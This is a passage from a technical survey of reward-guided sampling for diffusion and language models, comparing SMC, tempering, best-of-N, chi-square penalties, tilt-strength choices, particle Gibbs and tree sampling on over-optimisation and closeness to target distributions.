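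Kim and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards either an aesthetic score or PickScore, a model of human preferences. They checked for over-optimisation with two preference models not used in the steering, HPSv2 and ImageReward. They measured diversity by the entropy of the images' CLIP features (numerical descriptions from an image-and-text model) and by the average perceptual distance between pairs of images. Fine-tuned models reached high target rewards but did poorly on the other measures, while guidance without particles preserved diversity but gained little reward. DAS did well on every measure.

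In another test, each method could query the aesthetic score only 1,024 times. SEIKO, a fine-tuning method, scored 6.88 on aesthetics and −0.31 on ImageReward. DAS scored slightly lower on aesthetics (6.77) but much higher on ImageReward (1.25), and its images were more varied.

The most informative comparison is between SMC with and without tempering. Without tempering, SMC had a low ImageReward score even with 32 particles, whereas tempered SMC scored high on both the target reward and ImageReward with four or eight particles. Both versions have the same target distribution, so the difference must come from sampling error. This supports the claim that a more careful sampler can reduce over-optimisation.

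Kim and colleagues' results do not show that an exact sampler would avoid reward exploitation. Of all distributions with a given average proxy reward, the tilted one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, so sampling it faithfully avoids unnecessary distortion. The remaining distortion depends on β, which they recommend tuning. The held-out models may also share flaws with the target reward, since all of them learned from human judgements of images. Kim and colleagues compared samples directly with the target distribution only for two-dimensional mixtures, where their sampler was the closest of the methods they tried.

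### Coverage and the chi-square penalty

If the target itself is the problem, one remedy is to choose a different target. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much true reward any method can secure with an imperfect proxy. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on outputs from the base model, and let π* be a better distribution that we would like to match. Its coverage coefficient is

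C = average of π*(x)/p(x) under π*

which is one plus the chi-square divergence of π* from the base model. If π* always returns an answer that the base model gives 9% of the time, C is 1/0.09, or 11. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there are problems on which it falls short of π* by at least √C ε/4, however much computation it uses. A small average error under the base model says little about outputs that the base model rarely produces.

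For best-of-N, the shortfall is at most of order

C/N + ε√N

for rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. More draws make it likelier that a good output is present, but they also make it likelier that an overrated one wins. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the expression is smallest, at 0.22, for about 217 draws, and reaches 1 at 10,000. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the true reward does deteriorate in proportion to ε√N. The number of draws thus controls both the search and the caution, and no choice of N gets the best of both in general.

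Their alternative replaces the KL penalty in the steering objective with a chi-square penalty. The best distribution is then

p(x) × max(0, β (r(x) − c))

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Weights grow in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 10, no output becomes more than 11 times as probable as under the base model, while an exponential tilt can multiply a probability by up to 22,000. This limits the damage from a rare overrated output, and it also makes the target much easier to sample.

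In the three-answer example, the best chi-square target returns the good answer 82% of the time, compared with 32% for the best exponential tilt. The example suits the method because the flaw is rare. The tilt strength still matters, since at β = 100 the chi-square target also returns only flawed answers.

Huang and colleagues use rejection sampling to draw from this distribution. For a fixed β, their guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, and with the right β it matches the lower bound up to a constant. They note that the KL tilt can fail to meet this guarantee no matter which β is used. They compared their method with best-of-N on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), using Phi-3-Mini and a budget of 8,192 draws. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model.

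| Reward model | Best-of-N | Chi-square method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The method clearly helps with the weakest reward model and makes little difference with the better ones. The comparison favours the method somewhat, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best β but do not tune N for best-of-N.

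Hsu and colleagues object that the chi-square penalty can be too cautious. In their experiments, it avoided the late decline but stopped improving early. They argue for exponential weights when top scores are rare and linear weights when many outputs score near the top, and their rule mixes the two for each prompt based on the spread of its highest scores. Their theory gives only weak support for exponential weights, because their bounds for the two rules differ only in a small third-order term when top scores are rare. But in experiments, their mixed rule reached higher accuracy than the chi-square rule and also avoided the late decline. Its estimate of the spread is noisy below about 50 draws, so the rule is of little use with a handful of particles.

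### Do few particles protect?

Selecting one output from N draws can multiply an output's probability by at most N. When N is small, the selected output will therefore rarely be one that exploits a rare flaw, however strongly the target favours it. The table applies one-step weighting to the three-answer example at β = 5.

| N | Good | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
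| 64 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 1,024 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Target | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Sixteen draws give ten times the true reward of the exact target, and almost twice the true reward of the best exact tilt at any β. The sampling error protects the user from reward exploitation. Adding particles to sample more faithfully would lose most of the true reward.

This protection depends on the flaw being rarer than the good answers. If the proxy favours padded answers and 30% of the base model's answers are padded, best-of-4 returns a padded one 76% of the time. A separate safety check doesn't remove the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers samplers that discard answers a learned safety model rejects and then pick the remaining answer with the highest reward. If the safety model wrongly accepts an unsafe answer and the reward model overrates it, the sampler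 can pick it.

Repeated resampling weakens the protection much further, because h selections raise the cap from N to N^h. Suppose a flaw has a base probability of 1% and develops in several equally likely steps, such as a chain of confident but empty claims. At each check, the particles that have taken the next step score highest, and β is large enough for them to take every place. Four particles then return the flaw this often:

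| Selections | Chance of each step | Runs that return the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 37% |
| 8 | 0.56 | 74% |

Every row uses the same number of particles, but the rows differ in how often the sampler can reward a partial flaw, which overconfident scores for partial outputs make possible. The general bound weakens at the same rate. The average size of the proxy's error on the returned outputs is at most ε√(N^h), by the same argument that gives ε√N for best-of-N. For ε = 0.1 and four particles, this bound is 0.2 with one selection and 3.2 with five. The second value is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1, since the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

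Guided proposals remove the cap on distance from the base model. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's normal-distribution example, a single trajectory overshoots the best point without any selection. The untempered sampler that over-optimised in the experiments of Kim and colleagues combined a guided proposal with resampling, so using 32 particles did not limit how far it could move from the base model.

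## How should the tilt strength be chosen?

A user who sets β = 5 may get outputs with a much weaker tilt. In the two-outcome example, where a reward of 1 has probability 0.01 under the base model, one-step weighting with four particles at β = 5 returns a reward-1 output with probability 0.0386. The exact target gives a reward of 1 the same probability at β = 1.38. Even an infinite β raises the four-particle probability only to 0.0394, which the exact target reaches at β = 1.40.

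### Nominal and achieved tilt

The nominal tilt is the β that the user sets. The achieved tilt is the β at which the exact target has the same average reward as the sampler's outputs. The table gives the achieved tilt for one-step weighting in the two-outcome example.

| N | Nominal 1 | Nominal 2 | Nominal 5 | Nominal 10 | Nominal ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
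| 16 | 0.90 | 1.67 | 2.74 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 1.91 | 3.98 | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 4.73 | 7.02 | 7.09 |

With four particles, raising β from 5 to 10 has almost no effect. Someone tuning β on this sampler would see the reward level off and might conclude that the model can't produce samples with higher reward, when the limit is actually the number of particles.

One-step weighting never achieves more than the nominal tilt, but resampling during generation can. In the four-answer example at β = 1, misleading scores that removed every answer starting with b gave an average reward of 2.00, which corresponds to a tilt of about 1.2.

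### Estimating the achieved tilt

The average reward of the exact target rises with β, and its slope is the variance of the reward, as *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* shows in an appendix. We can therefore work backwards from an average reward to a tilt:

1. Draw a large pool of complete outputs from the base model for one prompt and record their rewards r_i.
2. Run the sampler many times on the same prompt, keep one output from each run, and average their rewards. Call the result m.
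3. Find the b for which Σ r_i exp(b r_i) / Σ exp(b r_i) equals m. Bisection works because the left side rises with b.

The error in b due to the limited number of runs is about the standard error of m divided by the variance of the reward at tilt b. In the two-outcome example with N = 4, 1,000 runs and a pool of 10,000 outputs would give b = 1.38 with a standard error of about 0.2.

The pool has to contain enough high-reward outputs to represent the target at b. If m exceeds the highest reward in the pool, no solution exists. The estimate is unreliable if only a few pool members have most of the weight at b.

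The method also assumes that the output distribution is close to some tilt of the base model. Greedy search in the four-answer example breaks this assumption. With four particles, its average reward is 0.99, which corresponds to a tilt strength of 0.27. That tilt would return the worst answer, aa, 40% of the time, but greedy search returns it 66% of the time.

Checking the rewards can reveal such cases. For an exact tilt, the logarithm of q(x)/p(x) plotted against reward is a straight line with slope β. For the greedy search, its values at rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.3, −3.6, −1.5 and 1.8, which do not lie on a straight line. For long outputs, one can instead compare the histograms of reward under q and p.

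### Trading particles against resampling

With the base model as proposal, the KL divergence of the output law from the base model is at most h log N, where h is the number of selections. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the target's divergence is β²s²/2. The sampler can therefore match the target only if

βs ≤ √(2h log N)

| Selections | Largest βs, N = 4 | Largest βs, N = 16 | Largest βs, N = 64 |
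|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 12.9 |

Doubling the number of selections raises this limit as much as squaring the number of particles. A sampler within this limit can still be inaccurate. With four particles and one selection, the TV distance at the limit is at least 0.31.

Extra selections help only if the scores for partial outputs are good. In the two-step version of the two-outcome example, one intermediate resampling with exact scores raises the achieved tilt from 1.38 to about 2.4. Extra selections also reduce variety. In *VGAS*, Kim (2026) measured this reduction on a discrete diffusion model that designs DNA sequences, using 20 particles and a proposal guided by the reward gradient. The reward is the sequence's predicted activity in a liver cell line.

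| Resampling interval | Median reward | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 6.85 | 49% |
| Every 2 steps | 6.51 | 62% |
| Every 4 steps | 6.49 | 85% |
| Every 8 steps | 6.35 | almost 100% |

Selecting at every step instead of every eighth step raised the reward by 8% and turned half of the sequences into duplicates. The duplication barely changed the average distance between pairs of sequences, which was 0.73 without selection and 0.72 with it, but the average distance from each sequence to its nearest neighbour fell from 0.62 to 0.004.

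Raising β can also reduce variety without improving the outputs. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* steered images with four particles and two resamplings at five fixed tilts, then returned the image with the highest reward. Each score below is an average over three benchmarks of how well images match their prompts.

| β | Average score | Surviving lineages |
|---|---|---|
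| 1 | 54.1 | 2.59 |
| 2.5 | 54.3 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 54.2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 54.0 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 1.06 |

A twentyfold increase in β left the score almost unchanged, while the number of lineages fell nearly to one. Choosing the best image at the end partly hides the effect of β, because this step favours high rewards at every setting.

### Raising β in stages

Statisticians have long used the ESS to decide how quickly to increase a tilt. They start at β = 0 and raise β in stages. At each stage, they find the increment δ for which the weights exp(δr) have a chosen ESS, such as N/2, and then resample. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for High-Dimensional Inverse Problems* (2013) credits this rule to Jasra and colleagues in 2011. *PASOA* (2024) uses the rule to design experiments, and its sampler goes straight to full strength once the remaining increment would keep the ESS above the chosen level.

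If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation s and the number of particles N is large, increasing the tilt strength β by δ leaves an effective sample size (ESS) of about N exp(−δ²s²). Keeping the ESS at N/2 allows steps of 0.83/s. With s = 0.3, each step is about 2.8, so going from β = 0 to β = 10 takes four stages.

*On the Convergence of Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (Beskos, Jasra and colleagues, 2013) proved that this procedure converges to the target as N grows, even though the stages depend on the particles, and that its errors satisfy a central limit theorem. *A connection between Tempering and Entropic Mirror Descent* (2023) concludes that ESS-based rules are simpler and more efficient than alternative proposals and have a firmer theoretical basis.

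Some cautions apply when the method moves to generative models:

- Between stages, the classical method moves every particle with a random step that leaves the current tilted distribution unchanged. Without such moves, the sampler only reselects from the same outputs, and extra stages can't find anything new.
- If the sampler doesn't resample at every stage, the ESS covers several increments at once. *Efficient Sequential Monte-Carlo Samplers for Bayesian Inference* (2015) recommends a conditional ESS, which measures each increment separately.
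- A small population can mislead the rule. In the 96% of four-particle runs that miss the rewarded outcome in the two-outcome example, the ESS is perfect at any β, so the rule jumps straight to full strength.

The rule also sets only the intermediate values of β, so the user still has to choose the final one. Alternatively, the user could fix the number of stages and accept the β they reach. In the example with s = 0.3, two stages would reach a β of about 5.6. Unlike this rule, the DAS schedule described earlier sets its stages in advance, regardless of the ESS.

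### Rescaling β at every step

Kim's sampler, VGAS, adapts the selection differently. It scores a partial sequence by the reward of its most likely completion and weights each particle by exp(β × rise in score). The standard deviation of these rises across particles shrinks during a run. With β fixed at 2, the standard deviation in the first fifth of the run was 3.7 times that in the last fifth for DNA, 9.0 times for proteins and 27.7 times for small molecules.

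A fixed β therefore selects harshly at the start and weakly at the end. On DNA with 20 particles, β = 10 kept the ESS near 3 for most of the run, while β = 0.5 kept it above 18. VGAS instead divides β by the current spread:

β_t = 2 / (standard deviation of the rises at step t)

On DNA, β_t rose from about 2.5 in the first fifth of the run to 10.7 in the last. With the same guided proposal, this schedule raised the median reward from 6.85 to 7.33. The share of sequences that passed a separate test not used to guide sampling rose slightly, from 97.9% to 99.1%.

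Kim proves that the rescaling changes the target. The rises in reward add up to the final reward when β is fixed, so the path doesn't matter, but with a changing β_t, later rises count for more. On DNA, gaining half a unit of reward near the end multiplies a particle's weight by a factor about 60 times as large as gaining it near the start. Two sequences with equal final rewards can therefore have very different weights.

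Rescaling also makes the selection insensitive to the units of the reward, so it needs less tuning. When Kim changed the reward scale ninefold, the median reward moved by 0.08 with rescaling and 0.47 without it. But with rescaling, doubling the reward to make it count twice as much against the base model has no effect on the selection.

Kim tested the sampler on a 64 × 64 grid with a known target, using the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance. Exact samples scored 0.016 and ordinary SMC scored 0.124. Kim's guided proposal scored 0.0254 without any selection and 0.0249 with particles and rescaling added, so nearly all of the improvement over SMC came from the proposal. Kim didn't test the same proposal with a fixed β, so the results don't show whether rescaling improves accuracy.

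### Guidance adds to the tilt

The weights in VGAS also leave out the correction for its guided proposal. Keeping the correction would make the target p(x) exp(βr(x)), however strong the guidance is. Without it, guidance and selection both tilt the outputs. For a fixed β, Kim shows that the effective tilt is approximately

β + κγ

where γ is the guidance strength and κ depends on how the sampler estimates the reward gradient.

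The formula explains why a sampler with a nominal β of 2 can behave as if β were much higher, but users can't calculate the effective β from it. Kim notes that the theory doesn't predict κ and that its error bound grows with sequence length. The bound is also proportional to γ when γ is small, so it may be of little use for the DNA experiments, which used γ = 11,000.

Measuring the effective tilt from samples would also be difficult here, because a base-model pool of ordinary size would contain few or no outputs with rewards as high as those from the guided proposal. The guided proposal alone reached a median reward of 6.35, whereas best-of-20 from the base model reached 1.81.

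### The smallest tilt that reaches a required reward

A user may find it easier to choose a required average reward, τ, than to choose β. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* uses the smallest β at which the target's average reward reaches τ. In the four-answer example, raising the average from 0.75 to 1.5 requires β = 0.76.

This choice changes the base model as little as possible. Let β be the tilt at which the average equals τ, and let Q be any other distribution whose average reward is at least τ. Then

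KL(Q‖p) − KL(p_β‖p) = KL(Q‖p_β) + β (E_Q[r] − τ)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so Q is at least as far from the base model as p_β is.

The practical version estimates β separately for each prompt and each checkpoint. It makes a quick preview image from each of the four particles, scores the previews with the preference model ImageReward, and searches for the smallest β that brings the weighted average score to 1. If the unweighted average is already at least 1 at the first checkpoint, β is zero and the sampler doesn't favour any particle.

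If no preview scores above 1, no finite β reaches the level. The sampler then uses

β = (τ − average reward) / variance of the rewards

which would be correct for normally distributed rewards. With four previews it can produce extreme values. Suppose they score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.35 and the variance 0.0125, so β is 52 and the best particle gets 99% of the weight. At β = 10 it would get 64%. The more alike the particles are, the more greedily this rule chooses among them.

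The adaptive rule scored 56.1 on average, compared with 54.5 for the best fixed β, and kept 1.95 lineages. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, where the rule scored 50.7 and no fixed β exceeded 47.3. On the other two, it only tied with the best fixed β, but that was 20 on one and 1 on the other, so the rule removed the need to tune β for each.

Raising τ from 1 to 1.5 to demand more reward lowered all three scores, one of them from 50.7 to 46.1. Because the scores come from separate evaluators, the drop may mean that the tilt passed the hacking threshold, but greedier selection among four particles could also cause it. The paper notes that coarse previews, few particles and the final choice of the best image all prevent exact sampling from the target.

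### Tuning in practice

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran SMC with 20 particles as a baseline in *Split Gibbs Discrete Diffusion Posterior Sampling*. They had to tune an exponent on the weights carefully, because otherwise resampling "can easily degenerate to arg max or uniform random sampling". Such an exponent multiplies the tilt strength, so any value other than 1 changes the target distribution.

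They also compared SMC with a known target on artificial sequences. The TV distance between the samples and the target, measured on the first two positions, was 0.25 for sequences of length 2, 0.39 for length 5 and 0.46 for length 10. Random variation in their 10,000 samples could account for at most about 0.2 of each figure. The samples were closer to the base distribution for longer sequences, as we would expect when the achieved tilt is weaker than the nominal one.

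A value of β that works for one reward rarely suits another. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* used an image-editing reward with a wider range than ImageReward, so it lowered the β of Feynman-Kac steering from 10 to 1.21. It chose this value by measuring the typical gap between the best and worst of four particles under each reward, then keeping β times the gap the same. This keeps selection equally strong but doesn't guarantee that it stays as accurate.

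### Can published settings reach their targets?

Singhal and colleagues steer images with four particles, five selections and β = 10. By the formula above, this setup can match its target only if the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation below about 0.37. The TV distance is at least 0.14 when the standard deviation is 0.3, and at least 0.8 when it is 0.5. ImageReward scores had a standard deviation of 0.90 across 400 images from 100 prompts. Part of that spread comes from differences between prompts, so the standard deviation for a single prompt could be above or below 0.37.

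Some methods use a very strong tilt. The recommended setting for SVDD, which picks one of several candidates at each denoising step, is β = ∞. LiDAR, a guidance method, weights 50 preview images with β = 5,000. At that setting, an image whose reward is 0.001 higher than another's gets 148 times the weight, so the best preview usually gets most of the total weight.

| Sampler | Particles | Nominal β | Can it reach the nominal target? |
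|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, images | 4 | 10 | Only for prompts whose rewards vary little |
| Yadala Chanchu and colleagues, toxic text | 8 | 10 | Possibly: 50 resamplings put the limit on βs at 14, so the quality of the scores matters more |
| Madhow and colleagues, three-sentence stories | Several settings | 10 | Plausibly: perfect stories only have to rise from 52% to 98% |
| Golowich and colleagues, prompt switching | 32 | 1 | Approximately for similar prompts, but with a measurable gap for distant ones |
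| Sargood and colleagues, one-step weighting | 8 or 64 | 1, with s = 1 | Nearly, judging by the rewards |
| Kim, DNA | 20 | 2 divided by the spread | There is no fixed reward tilt to reach |
| *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* | 4 | Smallest that reaches the required reward | No, because it returns the best image |
| SVDD | 4 or more candidates per step | ∞ | There is no finite tilt to reach |

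Three of these samplers use β = 10, but their tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In the story task, no story is more than about twice as probable under the target as under the base model. In image steering, a typical image from the target is about 90 times as probable under the target as under the base model when s = 0.3, and about 270,000 times when s = 0.5. A published β is therefore hard to interpret without the spread of rewards under the base model, which a few hundred unsteered outputs per prompt would be enough to estimate.

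## Which changes to the algorithm bring the samples closer to the target?

A particle sampler can miss its target because the particles start far from good outputs, the proposal rarely leads there, or resampling drops candidates that would have mattered later. Better look-ahead scores, lineage-preserving resampling, Learnable Chernoff Baselines and SMC with rejection sampling each reduce part of this error. Researchers have also changed where particles start and how they move, and have built samplers that revise earlier choices. Most of their experiments measure only reward, which a greedier sampler can raise while moving away from the target, so the few comparisons with a known target are more informative.

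### Better starting noise

Many diffusion samplers push each denoising step along the reward gradient, in proportion to the variance of the noise added at that step. This variance shrinks towards zero near the end. Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Ψ-Sampler*, conclude that late steps can do little to correct a badly placed particle. Oh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the number of particles needed after a poor start.

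Ψ-Sampler spends half of its reward evaluations on finding good starting noise. It samples the noise x from

p(x) exp(β r̂(x))

where p is the usual Gaussian and r̂ is the reward of the image that the model predicts from x in one step. The later weights divide by this first score, so the final target stays the same.

To draw from this distribution, Ψ-Sampler repeatedly proposes a change to the noise and accepts or rejects it:

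x′ = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) × (z + (√ε/2) β ∇r̂(x))

Here z is fresh Gaussian noise, ε is the step size and ρ = (1 − ε/4)/(1 + ε/4). Without the gradient term, this mixture of old and new noise leaves the Gaussian unchanged. The acceptance rate therefore stays usable even in the 65,536 dimensions of the image model FLUX, where a standard gradient-based chain needs much smaller steps.

Yoon and colleagues gave every particle method 1,000 reward evaluations per image task. One task was to place objects in given boxes, and another was to draw a given number of objects. Starting from Gaussian noise, SMC with reward gradients scored 0.417 on layout and had a counting error of 1.80. Ψ-Sampler got 0.467 and 0.85, and keeping the best of many random starting points gave 0.425 and 1.08. Scores from separate detection and counting models also improved. All of these results measure quality. The only comparison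 with a known target is a two-dimensional plot, which readers have to judge by eye.

A single chain can get stuck. For layouts, Oh and colleagues use a tilt strength of β = 50. Without the gradient term, a chain at that setting accepts only 0.7% of proposed changes that lower the score by 0.1, so it rarely moves from one good arrangement to another. Their method, PATHS, uses parallel tempering, which runs several chains at different tilt strengths. A chain with β divided by 8 accepts 54% of the same changes.

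Every five steps, PATHS proposes to exchange the states of neighbouring chains. If their tilt strengths are β₁ > β₂ and their current scores are r̂₁ and r̂₂, it accepts with probability

min(1, exp((β₁ − β₂)(r̂₂ − r̂₁)))

A better state always moves to the chain with the stronger tilt. A worse state sometimes moves there too, which keeps each chain's long-run distribution correct. PATHS takes its starting particles only from the chain with the full tilt.

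Oh and colleagues also allowed each method 1,000 reward evaluations. The table shows the average counting error on 20 prompts, split by the number of objects requested.

| Method | 25 or more objects | Fewer than 25 |
|---|---|---|
| SMC with gradients, Gaussian start | 3.25 | 1.31 |
| The same with tempering (DAS) | 3.11 | 0.90 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 4.18 | 0.64 |
| Best of four separate chains | 2.46 | 0.76 |
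| PATHS | 1.73 | 0.96 |

PATHS helped most with the hard prompts, as we would expect if single chains get stuck. But Ψ-Sampler did worse than SMC from Gaussian noise on those prompts, and slightly worse on layouts overall, which contradicts the results of Yoon and colleagues. The experiments used 50 layout images and 60 counting images, so chance could explain some of the disagreement. They measured rewards and image quality, not closeness to the target.

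Both methods replace exact draws from a Gaussian with approximate draws from a better distribution. If a chain stops too early, its starting particles follow the wrong distribution, and the later weights do not correct for that. PATHS picks its 20 starting particles from the last 60 states of one chain, so they are far from independent. At ρ = 0.78, states three steps apart have a correlation of about 0.47 even if the chain accepts every proposal and the gradient is negligible.

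### Better proposals

The usual guided proposal shifts the mean of each denoising step by σ²β∇r̂, where σ² is that step's noise variance. Correcting the weights for this shift preserves the target for large N but can make the weights very uneven. The reward must also be differentiable, and each step takes an extra backward pass through the network.

In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) tested whether gradients bring samples closer to a target. They steered unconditional image models towards each of ten classes, with a classifier's log-probability as the reward and β = 1. They measured closeness by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of image features between the samples and real images of the class. Every method had a budget of a million model calls.

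| Method | FID, MNIST digits | FID, CIFAR-10 | Average reward, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients only | 0.359 | 0.486 | −0.002 |
| SMC without gradients | 0.060 | 0.313 | −0.102 |
| SMC with gradients | 0.087 | 0.487 | −0.046 |
| SMC with gradients and tempering | 0.039 | 0.241 | −0.584 |

On CIFAR-10, ranking the methods by reward almost reverses their ranking by closeness to real images of the class. Adding gradients to SMC raised the reward but made the samples less like real images. Adding tempering, which applies the tilt gradually, brought the samples closer to real images than those from SMC alone. Real images are an imperfect stand-in for the target because the base model and the classifier both make errors, and the classifier is only about 85% accurate.

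Another approach is to learn a proposal that imitates the exact one-particle sampler. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), approximates the value function with a small network in repeated rounds:

1. Run SMC with the current network guiding the proposal.
2. Compute how much weight each finished trajectory still needs to match the target.
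3. Raise these weights to a power between 0 and 1, chosen so that the reweighted distribution stays within a set KL divergence of the current proposal.
4. Train the network to make the trajectories with large weights more probable, then repeat.

The third step, called the trust region, stops one lucky trajectory from dominating the training. Wang and colleagues prove that the exact reweighted distribution gets closer to the target in chi-square divergence as the power rises. But the sampler uses a network fitted to a few trajectories, and the theorem does not cover errors in that fit. The network also learns only from what the particles have found, so in the 85% of 16-draw runs that miss the rewarded outcome in the two-outcome example, the data contain no signal for updating it.

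On images, two rounds of four particles reached an ImageReward score of 0.979, compared with 0.945 for best-of-8 and 0.930 for Feynman-Kac steering with eight particles. Best-of-8 did better on both evaluations that were not used as the reward, including a test of whether images match their prompts (0.670 against 0.601). On text, three rounds of 16 particles reached a perplexity of 29.8, compared with 36.7 for steering with 48 particles, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. The share of distinct two-word sequences was also lower, at 0.77 against 0.83. The method's reward for text included a grammar score that the baseline's reward lacked, so the text results are not directly comparable. The budgets match in the number of trajectories but leave out training, and none of these results measures closeness to the target.

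*GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer et al., 2025) addresses a different weakness. SMC needs random steps so that copies of a particle can separate, but random denoising needs many small steps to be accurate. Deterministic denoising gives better images for the same number of model calls, but copies of a particle never separate.

GLASS Flows make a random jump from one noise level to another by drawing fresh noise once and then following a deterministic path. The pretrained denoiser can compute this path without further training. At each point on the path, the state before the jump and the current state are both noisy versions of the same unknown clean image. A weighted average combines them into a single, less noisy version, which the denoiser can process at the matching noise level.

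With eight particles and 400 model calls, the scores on ImageReward were as follows.

| Denoising steps | Best-of-8 | Feynman-Kac steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random steps | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Deterministic steps | 1.31 | not possible |
| GLASS, best setting | 1.32 | 1.40 |

Ordinary steering therefore lost to best-of-8 with deterministic steps, but GLASS reversed the result. Most of the rise from 1.19 to 1.40 came from better denoising, since steering with GLASS beat best-of-8 with GLASS by only 0.08. Better denoising changes the base model that the reward tilts, so it can improve images without reducing the sampling error. It can also help the sampling, because with few steps GLASS estimated the value function more accurately than ordinary random denoising did. But Holderrieth and colleagues judged steering only by reward and prompt matching, and did not compare its output with exact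 samples from the tilted distribution.

### Particle Gibbs, worked through

Standard SMC never returns to a choice it has made. Particle Gibbs, which Andrieu, Doucet and Holenstein published in 2010, keeps one finished output and makes it compete in the next run. Dang and colleagues applied the method to diffusion language models in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Run ordinary SMC once, draw one finished output according to weight, and store its whole history of partial outputs.
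2. Start a new run with N − 1 fresh particles. The stored output takes the remaining place and repeats its history step by step.
3. At each resampling, keep the stored output in its place. Fill the other N − 1 places with draws from all N particles according to weight, so they may copy the stored output's history up to that point.
4. At the end, draw one of the N outputs according to weight. This becomes the new stored output.
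5. Repeat from the second step.

If the stored output follows the target exactly, so does its replacement, because planting a target sample, as in the test that bounds Z from both sides, gives runs exactly the weighting that ordinary runs lack. A pass therefore leaves the target unchanged and cannot increase the output's TV distance from it.

The two-outcome example at β = 5 shows why the distance shrinks. With N = 4 and a single weighting step, each pass draws three new outputs. If the stored output has reward 0, the pass replaces it with a reward-1 output only 2.9% of the time, mainly because the base model rarely produces one. If the stored output has reward 1, the pass replaces it with a reward-0 output 1.9% of the time. The chain therefore keeps a reward-1 output for 51 passes on average and a reward-0 output for 34. Over a long chain, the stored output has reward 1 in 60% of passes,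 which matches the target.

Each pass of particle Gibbs removes 4.9% of the remaining error. The first run takes four draws and each later pass takes three, so we can compare particle Gibbs with one large run with the same total number of draws.

| Total draws | Probability of reward 1, one large run | Probability of reward 1, particle Gibbs with N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.135 | 0.140 |
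| 64 | 0.351 | 0.392 |
| 256 | 0.534 | 0.591 |
| 1,024 | 0.585 | 0.600 |

With 16 draws, both methods fail because they usually haven't found a reward-1 output. With 256, the TV distance is 0.066 for the large run and 0.009 for particle Gibbs. The error of a single run shrinks roughly as 1/N once N is large, whereas the error of particle Gibbs shrinks exponentially with the number of passes. Particle Gibbs takes longer, because its passes must run one after another, while a large run can process its particles in parallel. Its successive outputs are also often identical, so a user who wants varied outputs needs to run separate chains.

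Long outputs are harder for particle Gibbs because, with few particles, it revises their endings easily but their openings very slowly. If all weights are equal, the new output's ancestry joins the stored history with probability 1/N at each selection, where N is the number of particles. After 20 selections, the chance that a pass has replaced the opening is (1 − 1/N)^20, which is 0.3% with four particles and 53% with 32.

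### Diffusion Tree Sampling

Diffusion Tree Sampling, the method of Jain and colleagues, keeps every trajectory it has generated. Each node of the tree is a noisy state, and its branches are possible next states drawn from the base model. The sampler repeats four operations:

1. Select: starting at the root, choose among the existing branches with probability proportional to their estimated values.
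2. Expand: at a node with room for another branch, draw a new state from the base model. Nodes that the sampler visits more often may have more branches.
3. Roll out: continue from the new state to a finished output and add the whole path to the tree.
4. Back up: compute the finished output's reward, then update each earlier node's value to the average of its branches' values.

The backup lets later completions change how often the sampler chooses an earlier letter. In the four-answer example at β = 1, if the first completion of the letter a is aa, the estimated value of a is 1, well below the true 2.735. If nine of the first ten completions are aa and one is ab, the estimate becomes 2.91, and the sampler chooses a about as often as it should. By then, SMC might already have dropped every particle beginning with a.

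For bounded rewards, Jain and colleagues prove that the tree method's samples converge to the target as the number of rollouts grows. In the image test described above, the method had the lowest FID on both datasets, at 0.014 on MNIST and 0.195 on CIFAR-10, and it matched the best competing FID with as few as a tenth of the model calls. Its average reward on CIFAR-10 was −0.305, well below the averages of the two methods that use gradients without tempering. In two dimensions, where exact target samples were available, its samples were the closest to the target and kept improving as the budget grew.

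This is good evidence of better sampling at equal compute, although the budget was large. The tree suits a user who wants many samples for the same prompt, because drawing from a finished tree takes no further model calls. But these draws only return outputs already in the tree, so drawing far more samples than the tree has leaves gives repeats. The method is also harder to run in parallel than SMC, though Jain and colleagues batch the model calls for nodes at the same noise level.

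### Replica exchange for language models

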